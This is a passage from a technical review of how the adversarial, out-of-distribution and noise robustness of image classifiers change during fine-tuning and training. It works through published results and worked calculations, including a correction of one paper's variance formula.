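Some of the rise was inevitable because a model with a random final layer has close to chance accuracy, and robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to these random parameters adapting to the task, and the later fall to the model relying more on non-robust features, patterns that help prediction but that a small attack can reverse.

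The attack's budget was only an eighth of the typical 8/255, and a larger one might have hidden the whole effect. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, fine-tuned a version of CLIP, a model pretrained to match pictures with text, on the ImageNet photographs. Under an attack with a budget of 4/255, its robust accuracy was 0.00% both before and after fine-tuning. The model had no robustness to lose at that budget, though its robustness may have changed at smaller ones.

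Li and colleagues used only PGD because testing so many checkpoints takes a long time, and they argue that it is reliable for models without defences. All their evidence comes from one pretrained network, and they leave other kinds of network and attack to future work. They also tried a much larger dataset, Places365, with about 1.8 million photographs, but accuracy levelled off at about 50% and robustness at about 5%, too low to show a clear trend. They did not measure noise stability, so we don't know whether it would have followed the same curve.

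### The area under the trade-off curve

To compare the methods, Li and colleagues plot each checkpoint by its accuracy and robustness. They discard every checkpoint that another one beats on both scores. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, which shows the run's best combinations of accuracy and robustness. They summarize each run by the area under this frontier, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

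Suppose a run has four checkpoints. Their robustness and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.60, then 0.25 and 0.70, then 0.20 and 0.85, and finally 0.10 and 0.90. The first checkpoint drops out because the next one beats it on both scores. If we draw the frontier through the other three as a staircase, the area is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.21

Li and colleagues obtained these areas:

| Dataset | BitFit | Compacter | (IA)³ | LoRA | Adapter | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
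|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| CUB-200 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

BitFit has the largest area on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it is 81.5% and 75% above the average of the seven methods. Compacter comes first on the other three datasets, by 24% over the average on Caltech-256, 34.6% on CUB-200 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs. (The paper's abstract gives the 57.5% to Caltech-256, which doesn't match its own table.)

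Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks, and that complex tasks need methods such as Compacter that work in or around the attention layers. The table supports this only weakly. Compacter leads BitFit by just 0.01 on each of the three harder datasets, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between repeated runs, so BitFit may be as good as Compacter there too. LoRA and Adapter also work in or around the attention layers, but they have the two smallest areas on Caltech-256, below linear probing and full fine-tuning.

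The area is also a poor guide to the finished model's robustness. It can't exceed the run's highest robustness times its highest accuracy, so BitFit's area of 0.33 on Caltech-256 means its robustness peaked at 33% or more. Li and colleagues note that simpler methods such as BitFit reach higher peaks but lose robustness faster. The area reflects the peak but not the later loss, because a bad checkpoint late in the run never makes it smaller. A developer who keeps only the last checkpoint may therefore get little of the peak robustness. When the team varied the size and position of the trainable parts and tested only the final models, robustness was low in all of them and differed little.

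The trade-off was steeper on some datasets than on others. On CIFAR-10, robustness stayed fairly steady while accuracy gained its last two points. On Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, robustness dropped sharply over the last ten points of accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is easy for this network because ImageNet-21k already covers its ten classes, while telling 200 species of bird apart forces the network to rely on fine, fragile details. That is plausible, although the datasets also differ in image resolution and other ways. Robustness can still be low where the trade-off is gentle. Under full fine-tuning, the area was 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.26 on Caltech-256.

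### Pictures in an unfamiliar style

Out-of-distribution accuracy, by contrast, did not peak and then collapse. DomainNet contains 586,575 pictures in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one style and tested it on the others. Its accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose along with its accuracy on the style it was trained on, and levelled off somewhat lower. Both slipped slightly at the end, probably because of overfitting.

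The ranking of the methods also changed. Full fine-tuning had the highest peak accuracy on unfamiliar styles, averaging 73%, and linear probing had the lowest, at 61%. Under attack, full fine-tuning had a below-average area on all five datasets. A developer could therefore favor or reject full fine-tuning, depending on which kind of robustness matters.

However, the team attacked one set of models and tested another on unfamiliar styles. The evidence would be stronger if both tests had used the same checkpoints. The choice of test pictures may also affect some of the DomainNet results. Models fine-tuned on photographs averaged 64% on the other styles, compared with 72% for those fine-tuned on quick drawings, even though photographs are closest to the pretraining data. But the average for models fine-tuned on quick drawings leaves out quick drawings, which makes their test easier if that style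 is the hardest for the other models.

### Effective robustness

Researchers can also ask how high out-of-distribution accuracy ought to be, given a model's ordinary accuracy. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, followed this comparison through fine-tuning. Across many finished models, ordinary accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy very well. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats the prediction:

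effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − predicted out-of-distribution accuracy

The prediction comes from a line fitted to a collection of finished models, after converting each accuracy a to its logit, ln( a / (1 − a) ). For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a newer test set that its makers built by repeating the original procedure, Andreassen and colleagues found

logit(predicted accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ordinary accuracy) − 0.4896

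The CLIP figures from Chopra and colleagues can serve as an example, assuming that both teams used the same version of ImageNetV2. Before fine-tuning, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 63.35%, which has a logit of 0.547. The formula turns this into 0.015, and converting back gives a predicted accuracy of 50.4%. CLIP actually scored 56.48%, so its effective robustness was about 6.1 percentage points. The same calculation for two other versions gives:

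| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.35% | 56.48% | 50.4% | 6.1 points |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 74.86% | 63.75% | 62.6% | 1.1 points |
| WiSE-FT | 70.20% | 61.06% | 57.5% | 3.6 points |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 7.3 points but lowered effective robustness to the same data shift by 5.0 points. Effective robustness fell because the accuracy gain was smaller than the model's improvement on ImageNet would predict. WiSE-FT, which blends the parameters from before and after fine-tuning, scored between the pretrained and fine-tuned models on both measures.

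To track this change, Andreassen and colleagues took networks pretrained on up to 300 million images, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and tested them after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through and then declined, while ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy both kept rising. By the end of fine-tuning, effective robustness had vanished on ImageNetV2 and on CIFAR-10.1, a similar replacement test set for CIFAR-10. Some of it remained on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

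Comparing half-trained models with finished ones is not enough to produce the peak, because networks that started from random parameters had no significant effective robustness at any point in training. Peaks were generally higher with larger networks and with larger, more varied pretraining data.

At its peak, the most accurate of these networks correctly classified 237 ImageNet pictures that every model in the comparison collection got wrong, about a tenth of all such pictures. By the end of fine-tuning, its right and wrong answers were much more like theirs. So the decline reflected a real change in the model, even though its total score on the new test set was still rising.

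Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning, but none worked. In one experiment, a network's accuracy on ImageNet, its pretraining task, dropped from 69% to 39% as it learned CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but didn't improve effective robustness. This counts against the idea that the network loses effective robustness simply because it forgets its pretraining task. Changing the labels or the difficulty of the training examples didn't preserve effective robustness either.

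Effective robustness also stops being useful when all the models have nearly the same ordinary accuracy. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares blood-cell image models with ordinary accuracies between 98% and 99.7%. That range was too narrow to fit a reliable line, and the score mostly repeated the models' ranking on the new data.

### When the model can already do the task

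Fine-tuning doesn't always raise raw out-of-distribution accuracy. In the experiment by Chopra and colleagues, it lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 68.83% to 60.85%, but raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 and on a set of sketches. The average over the three hardly changed, from 55.58% to 55.98%, despite the eight-point loss on ImageNet-R. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports that ordinary fine-tuning severely harms such models' performance on out-of-distribution data.

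The starting point probably explains much of the difference from the earlier results. A network with a random final layer begins near chance on every test set, so its scores have to rise if it learns anything. CLIP can already classify ImageNet pictures before fine-tuning by comparing them with the names of the classes, so its scores can fall as early as the first update.

Even so, some abilities of such models improve before they decline. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tracked six CLIP-type models. In one test, the models had to match photographs with descriptions that left out the class name. In the clearest case, a model fine-tuned on CUB-200 was best at matching birds outside its training classes after about 20 passes through the data, but best at naming the CUB-200 birds after 60. In other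 runs, matching peaked at or after the checkpoint that was best at naming, so stopping early would not always have helped.

An early peak in robustness may not require pretraining, at least in the network's internal responses. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the first layers of a network trained from scratch responded most similarly to clean and corrupted versions of the same picture early in training, and less similarly later.

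## Why can robustness fall while accuracy improves?

Accuracy can rise while robustness falls if a model comes to rely more on non-robust features. Li and colleagues gave this explanation for the decline in robustness they measured during fine-tuning. For it to hold, ordinary data must contain non-robust features, and models must learn them later than robust ones. There is good evidence that ordinary data contain such features, but it is much less certain that models learn them later.

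### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

The standard example comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). It has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of numbers. One number, the strong feature, equals y with a fixed probability, here 95%, and −y otherwise. The others, the weak features, are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η · y and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

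Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03 for the class +1 but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average then has the wrong sign only when it is more than three standard deviations below its mean. A classifier that uses this average is therefore right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses the strong feature.

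An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06 can subtract 0.06 from each weak feature of a class +1 input, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03. The accuracy of the classifier that relies on this average drops from 99.87% to 0.13%. The same attack only moves a strong feature of 1 to 0.94, so the classifier that uses it is still right 95% of the time.

The attack shifts each weak feature by only 6% of that feature's standard deviation. But it shifts all 10,000 in the same direction, so their average moves by six of its own standard deviations.

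A classifier can also combine the two kinds of feature. Divide the average of the weak features by 0.01, so that it has a standard deviation of 1, and add r times the strong feature. Lowering r then shifts the classifier from the strong feature to the weak ones:

| Weight r on the strong feature | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
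| 5 | 95.1% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 40.7% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| 1 | 99.88% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 0 (weak features only) | 99.87% | 0.13% | 2.6% |

Going down the table, a learner gains almost five points of accuracy and loses nearly all its robustness. The last column comes from a theorem that Tsipras and colleagues prove for every possible classifier, not just these. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's error rate is δ, then

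robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19 times the error rate.

The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%, and it comes from inputs whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. Such an input may be an ordinary input of class −1 with a misleading strong feature, which is true of 5% of that class. Or it may be an attacked input of class +1 whose strong feature is right, which is true of 95% of that class. The attack makes the two look exactly alike, so a classifier that labels them by their weak features gets the 5% right and the 95% wrong. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the data distribution itself.

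Tsipras and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. They ranked the pixels by how strongly each one correlates with the label and trained the classifier on only the top-ranked ones. Beyond a certain point, adding pixels with weaker correlations raised accuracy but lowered robustness. Roughly, a pixel helps under attack only if its correlation with the label is larger than the maximum perturbation the attack can make.

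### A fine-tuning version of the example

Li and colleagues adapted this example to argue that robustness depends on how many parameters fine-tuning changes. Their pretrained classifier ignores the strong feature and gives each of the d weak features a weight of 1/d. Fine-tuning then adds another 1/d to k of these weights. For the class +1, they calculate that the resulting score has a mean of η(d + k)/d and a variance of (d + k)/d². A bell curve is above zero 99% of the time if its mean is 2.33 standard deviations above zero, so they conclude that 99% accuracy requires

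η ≥ 2.33 / √(d + k)

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so k = d, and the requirement drops from 2.33/√d to 2.33/√(2d). Li and colleagues infer that full fine-tuning lets a model reach high accuracy by combining even weaker features, which makes it more vulnerable.

The mean is correct, but the variance is not. The formula treats the extra weight on a feature as if it belonged to a new, independent feature. In fact, doubling a feature's weight doubles its random part too, which multiplies its variance by four. The d − k unchanged features contribute 1/d² each and the k changed ones contribute 4/d² each, so

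variance = (d − k)/d² + 4k/d² = (d + 3k)/d²

and the requirement becomes

η ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k) / (d + k)

With k = d, this is 2.33/√d, the same as before fine-tuning. The value doesn't change because full fine-tuning in this example doubles every weight. That doubles the score without changing its sign, so every prediction stays the same, with or without an attack.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the original formula implies that full fine-tuning raises accuracy from 99.87% to 99.999%. The corrected formula gives 99.87% both before and after fine-tuning. Changing only a third of the weights lowers accuracy slightly, to 99.77%, because the classifier then gives unequal weights to equally informative features.

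The version that Li and colleagues published in 2025 at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, contains the same equations. Even with the right variance, the argument would have two other problems. Fine-tuning can't change η, the strength of the weak features, because it is a property of the data. The pretrained classifier also ignores the strong feature, so under an attack of 2η it has almost no robustness for fine-tuning to reduce.

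Their related claim about simpler tasks still holds after the correction. If a task has only 100 weak features instead of 10,000, each must be ten times as strong for the classifier to reach 99% accuracy (0.233 instead of 0.0233), and an attacker needs a change ten times as large to reverse them. But this follows from the original example and is not evidence about fine-tuning.

The error doesn't affect the team's measurements, but it removes their theoretical reason for expecting full fine-tuning to be less robust than methods that change fewer parameters.

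### Non-robust features in photographs

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) showed that real data contain something like the weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on pictures that seem to have the wrong labels.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number computed from the input, such as how furry an image is, shifted so that its average is zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each input. A non-robust feature, such as the average of the weak features, is useful but not robustly useful.

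Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Make a small adversarial change to the photograph, so that an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Put the changed photograph in a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on this set, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

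If the adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the network under attack, the new network would learn nothing of use from them. Instead, it did well on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes of animals:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
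| Changed photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the visible content of each training picture pointed to the wrong label. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call ordinary dogs cats. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have relied heavily on patterns in the adversarial changes, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

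A small part of the 63.3% accuracy may come from robust features, because the adversarial changes weakly affect those too. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh for this finding. This effect can't explain the accuracy in the last row, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

In one experiment, researchers built a set of pictures that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack. The training method was the same as for an ordinary network, so the difference in robustness came from the data.

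Non-robust features may not be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit such features. A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), questions whether non-robust features are useful at all. That dispute matters less here, because a pattern that is useful only to ordinary image classifiers can still make them more accurate and less robust.

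Accuracy doesn't always require a loss of robustness, either. Ilyas and colleagues describe another artificial task in which, unlike in the example with 10,000 weak features, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training still finds an accurate classifier that isn't robust, because nothing in the loss favours the robust one. It's unclear which task is closer to real photographs, so when robustness falls during training, we can't assume that it had to.

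All these experiments used finished networks, so they don't show when during training a network starts to rely on non-robust features. Li and colleagues tracked robustness over time but didn't check which features their models used at each checkpoint. Repeating the relabelling experiment with attacks on successive checkpoints would be one direct test of their explanation. If it is right, a new network should learn more from attacks on the final model than from attacks on the model at update 400, when robustness peaked.

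### Which patterns does training find first?

The example of Tsipras and colleagues compares possible classifiers. It doesn't predict that robustness will fall during training, because nothing in it implies that training starts at the top of the table and moves down. A short calculation, which isn't in their paper, suggests that training would not follow that order.

Suppose a classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one small step of ordinary training with the logistic loss, a common choice for two classes. This step gives each feature a weight proportional to its average agreement with the label, which is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the strong feature and 0.03 for each weak one. There are so many weak features that together they dominate after this one step. The table's r is then 0.3, accuracy is already 99.94%, and robust accuracy is 0.3%. Full training raises r to 0.49 and robust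 accuracy to only about 0.5%, so the classifier has almost no robustness at any point in training.

If the strong feature is ten times larger, equal to +10 or −10, but no more reliable, the first step also gives it a weight ten times larger. Its contribution to the score therefore grows a hundredfold, and r becomes 30. The classifier now follows the strong feature almost completely, so its accuracy and robust accuracy are both 95%. Rescaling a feature doesn't change the information in it, so full training still ends at almost the same place as before. From the first step to the end of training, accuracy rises from 95% to 99.95%, and robust accuracy falls from 95% to below 1%.

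Robustness falls during training only if the data contain both robust and non-robust features and the robust ones are easier to learn. In this example, the robust features are easier to learn if they are large.

Photographs may well meet this condition. A picture's low frequencies are its gradual changes in colour and brightness, such as a dark animal against a pale wall. Its high frequencies are fine details such as fur, sharp edges and grain. Because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, coarse patterns tend to vary much more from one picture to the next than fine ones. The coarse patterns therefore resemble the enlarged strong feature, so we might expect a network to learn them early.

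The theory of very wide networks gives some support for this. If a network is wide enough and training takes small enough steps, its learning splits into separate patterns, each with its own speed. Mathematicians call this speed an eigenvalue, λ. After training for a time t, the network has learned a share of the pattern equal to

1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose one pattern has λ = 1 and another has λ = 0.01. At t = 3, the network has learned 95% of the faster pattern and 3% of the slower one. The network doesn't learn 95% of the slower one until t = 300.

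In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) calculated these patterns for several network designs, including some that separate cars from planes in CIFAR-10. They tested how well each pattern predicts the label, with and without an attack. The robust patterns overwhelmingly had the largest eigenvalues, so a wide network would learn them first. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that as ordinary training continues, the network learns the slower patterns and becomes more accurate but less robust.

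However, they set a low standard for robustness, counting a pattern as robust if an attack can't reduce its accuracy to zero. They also found that a classifier using only the robust patterns of an ordinary network classifies poorly under attack. The theory describes networks whose patterns stay fixed during training, but in practice these patterns often change a great deal.

"Low frequency" can also describe the classifier instead of the picture. A low-frequency classifier changes its answer slowly as the input changes, so the boundary between its classes is smooth. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns* (2019) illustrates this with points in a disc, divided into two classes by a wavy line. The labels contain 10% random errors. The network first separates the classes with an almost straight line and then learns the waves. At the end of training it also fits the wrong labels.

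Robustness depends on how far typical inputs are from the decision boundary compared with how far an attack can move them. Researchers often use early models' tendency toward smooth boundaries to explain why these models might be robust, but a smooth boundary isn't enough. The classifier that averages 10,000 weak features has a perfectly flat boundary, and an attack of 0.06 still defeats it.

Li and Li (2024), however, prove in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* that a small network with ordinary training can learn mainly non-robust features. They treat a picture as a set of patches. Robust features, like a cat's ears, are strong but appear in only a few patches, while non-robust features, like the texture of its fur, are faint but appear in many.

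The network responds to a faint signal in proportion to the cube of the signal's strength, so early in training, how fast it learns a feature depends on the sum of the feature's cubed strengths across the patches. Suppose a robust feature has strength 1 in one patch and a non-robust feature has strength 0.2 in each of 1,000 patches. The sum is 1 for the robust feature and 1,000 × 0.2³ = 8 for the non-robust one. If the network starts out equally sensitive to both, it initially learns the non-robust feature eight times as fast.

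The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. Li and Li assume that the faint features outweigh the strong ones when added up this way, while Tsilivis and Kempe calculate the speeds from real pictures but for idealised networks. Finding out whether a real network learns robust features first therefore requires measurement. The early peak that Li and colleagues found fits that order, but part of the rise came from a random final layer learning the task, so the peak doesn't clearly support the theory that robust features come first.

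### Do the first layers lose robustness?

Yang and colleagues found that the first layers' responses to clean and corrupted pictures grew less alike as training went on. In a ResNet18, this similarity fell more steeply for more severe corruptions, while the similarity in deeper layers rose and fell without a steady trend. They attribute the decline to the first layers developing robust features early and then losing them as training continues on clean pictures.

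If so, preserving the early layers should help, and they tried this in two ways. One was to freeze the first layers early in training and keep training only the rest of the network. The other was to train the whole network as usual for a while, reset the first layers to an earlier saved state, and continue with a much lower learning rate for those layers.

They tested freezing and restoring on a ResNet50 trained from scratch on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data). On ImageNet-C, a version of the test set with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, accuracy rose from 39.2% with ordinary training to 42.5% with freezing and 43.1% with restoring. These are sizeable gains for methods that add no parameters and need no extra training data. Both methods also reduced errors when a disturbance affected the middle and high frequencies of an image, which fits the idea that ordinary training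 makes the first layers too sensitive to fine detail.

The gains often came with some loss of ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues also combined freezing and restoring with five established training techniques on ImageNet. In nine of the ten combinations, accuracy on clean pictures fell by between 1.9 and 2.6 points. Average corruption error, which adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption, fell in all ten, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. On a smaller 100-class version of ImageNet, the gain in robustness was sometimes much larger relative to the loss in accuracy. For example, a wide ResNet50 lost less than one point of clean accuracy, and its corruption error fell by about 11 points.

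The timing experiments raise a problem for this explanation, though. Yang and colleagues froze the first layers of a ResNet18 at different epochs, from 0 to 40. Accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly the later they froze the layers, but it always stayed above that of ordinary training. This was true even at epoch 0, when the layers' parameters are still random and, in the published procedure, freezing keeps them that way permanently.

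If random layers work about as well as layers with several epochs of training, the benefit can't depend on robust features that the layers learned in those epochs. The restoring experiments point the same way. The saved states came from epochs 0 to 30, and the choice made little difference. (This evidence is a bit weaker, as restored layers can go on learning, though slowly.)

High similarity early in training doesn't show that the layers have learned something robust, either. An untrained layer mixes nearby pixels arbitrarily but may keep much of the picture's overall structure, so if a clean picture and its corrupted copy look alike, the layer will probably respond to them similarly. In the same way, the model that always answers "cat" is perfectly stable before it has learned anything.

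Training the first layers longer on clean pictures seems to make them more sensitive to corruption, and limiting that training helps. But the experiments don't show the other half of the explanation, that these layers first become robust. To test that, one could compare random first layers with layers frozen after one, five and ten epochs, over several runs, and report both clean and corruption accuracy. A clear peak in corruption accuracy after epoch 0 would support the claim that robustness emerges during training.

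Yang and colleagues measured how the responses of individual layers changed during training, but their ImageNet-C scores compare finished networks. The 39.2% figure therefore shows that ordinary training ends with less corruption robustness than it could have. Their main results don't show that the same network classified corrupted pictures better at an earlier checkpoint, although their name for the effect, "robustness fading", could suggest that it did.

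The whole network's accuracy on corrupted pictures may well have risen for most of training, because a network that can barely tell clean pictures apart won't classify corrupted ones well. Andreassen and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where effective robustness fell while out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising. Yang and colleagues tested corruptions, not adversarial attacks, so we don't know whether freezing the first layers would prevent the fall in robust accuracy that Li and colleagues measured under PGD.

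## Why can noise stability hold while adversarial robustness falls?

Random noise raises or lowers thousands of pixel values independently, so most of its effects on a model's answer cancel out. An attack chooses whether to raise or lower each value so that the effects add up. A model can therefore become much easier to attack without its answers becoming less stable under noise. The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which has a single flat boundary between two classes.

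### One flat boundary

A linear classifier, like the simplified version of Pejo's film-review model, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant b, and answers according to the sign of the total:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Multiplying the weights and the constant by the same positive number doesn't change any answers, so we can scale them until the squares of the weights add up to 1. The size of the score is then the straight-line distance from the input to the boundary, which we call m.

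Under Gaussian noise of size σ, the change in the score is a weighted sum of independent bell curves, so it is also a bell curve, with variance

σ² · (w₁² + w₂² + …) = σ²

The noise therefore moves the score by a typical amount σ, however the classifier distributes its weight. It flips the answer if it moves the score by more than m in the wrong direction. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, we get

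probability of a flip = Φ(−m/σ)

An attacker with a budget of ε per input number does better. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every number that has a positive weight by ε and raises every number that has a negative weight by ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described this attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Each change moves the score by ε times the size of the weight, always in the harmful direction, so the answer flips if

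ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) > m

So the effect of noise depends on the squares of the weights, and the effect of an attack depends on their absolute values. If k inputs share the weight equally, each weight has size 1/√k, so the squares still add up to 1 but the absolute values add up to √k.

Take pictures of 3,072 numbers, as in CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.1 and ε = 8/255. Suppose that the model classifies every test picture correctly and that all of them lie at the same distance from the boundary. (The calculation ignores the limits of the colour scale.)

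| Inputs that share the weight | Distance m | Noise stability | Attack moves the score by | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 99.87% | 0.13 | 100% |
| 3,072 | 0.30 | 99.87% | 1.74 | 0% |
| 16 | 0.15 | 93.32% | 0.13 | 100% |

If training spread the weight from 16 inputs to all 3,072 and left the distance at 0.30, noise stability would stay constant while robust accuracy collapsed. The collapse would come once the weight was spread over 92 inputs, because ε · √92 is just over 0.30.

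Noise stability can also fall while adversarial robustness rises. If training concentrated the weight on 16 inputs and the distance halved, noise stability would fall from 99.87% to 93.32%, and robust accuracy would rise from 0% to 100%. A developer who tracked only noise stability would think the model was getting less robust.

The attacker needs a budget of m divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the same ratio to explain why inputs with many dimensions are easy to attack. With m = 0.30, the attacker needs about 19/255 against the model that uses 16 inputs, but only 1.4/255 against the one that uses all 3,072.

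The classifier that averaged 10,000 weak features was fragile for the same reason. Real linear classifiers can be just as fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell threes from sevens in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original pictures and 99% under an attack with ε = 0.25.

### A noise score near 100% can hide a shrinking distance

Robustness can also fall without any change in how the model spreads its weight across the inputs. Suppose the classifier uses all 3,072 inputs and the distance to the boundary halves from 0.6 to 0.3. An attack with a budget of 2/255 moves the score by 0.43, so it fails before the change and succeeds afterwards. Noise stability at σ = 0.1 falls only from almost exactly 100% to 99.87%. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, with one noisy copy of each, this is about 13 more flips, which is easy to overlook.

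With stronger noise (σ = 0.3), noise stability would fall from 97.7% to 84.1%. A score that stays close to 100% may therefore only mean that the noise is too weak to reveal the change.

Close to any one input, a neural network often behaves like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) use this approximation in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They calculate that a small attack that can change each pixel by up to ε raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For many common network designs, they prove that before training starts, this sum grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

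A shrinking distance is the likelier cause in networks trained from scratch, because spreading the gradient's weight further probably could not do much damage. If the gradient's 3,072 values were initially like independent draws from a bell curve, their absolute values would add up to about 44 times the gradient's length. This ratio can't exceed about 55, which it reaches when all the values are equal in size, so training could raise it by only about a quarter. Computing the ratio at successive checkpoints would show whether real networks follow this pattern.

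Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report larger gradients late in training. When they kept training after the training loss had reached its minimum, test accuracy could still improve, but robustness fell severely. The last few points of accuracy required much larger gradients. A larger gradient brings the decision boundary closer to the input unless the correct class's lead over the other classes grows by at least the same factor.

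### Curved boundaries

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the comparison to networks with curved decision boundaries. They compared the smallest change in any direction that flips a network's answer with the smallest change in a random direction that does so, measuring each change by its straight-line (Euclidean) length rather than per pixel.

In a space with d dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to a flat boundary, so a random change has to be about √d times as long as the shortest change that reaches it. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. If the nearest boundary is 0.3 away, a random change typically needs a length of about 17 to cross it. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of only about 5.5, so it usually doesn't cross the boundary.

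They also considered an attacker who can use only r directions, chosen at random. The required length then falls from √d to √(d/r) times the shortest distance. With 1% of the directions, the attacker needs a change ten times the shortest distance, or about 3 in the same example. That is shorter than the noise, which almost never flips the answer. So a model can be very stable under pure noise and still fail when an attacker controls a small part of the noise. In one demonstration, they combined faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" into an invisible change that made a network classify a picture as a pineapple.

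These ratios hold approximately on a curved boundary only if it is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues define curvature using the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point without crossing it, so a flatter boundary has a larger radius. For an attacker limited to 1% of the directions, their theorem requires the radius to be at least 500 times the distance from the picture to the boundary. For a single random direction in CIFAR-10, the radius must be more than 15,000 times that distance.

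Such a strict condition is hard to check in a real network. In one network, a rough estimate from a two-dimensional slice met the condition for an attacker limited to a thousandth of the directions. But the predictions worked well in practice. Across four pairings of network and dataset, with attackers limited to as little as 1% of the directions, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) also found that the square-root rule predicts the robustness of deep image classifiers to fully random noise.

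A strongly curved boundary can widen the gap between the scores further. If narrow spikes of the region where the model answers wrongly grew towards the test pictures during training, adversarial robustness would fall but noise stability would barely change.

### Are the two kinds of error really one problem?

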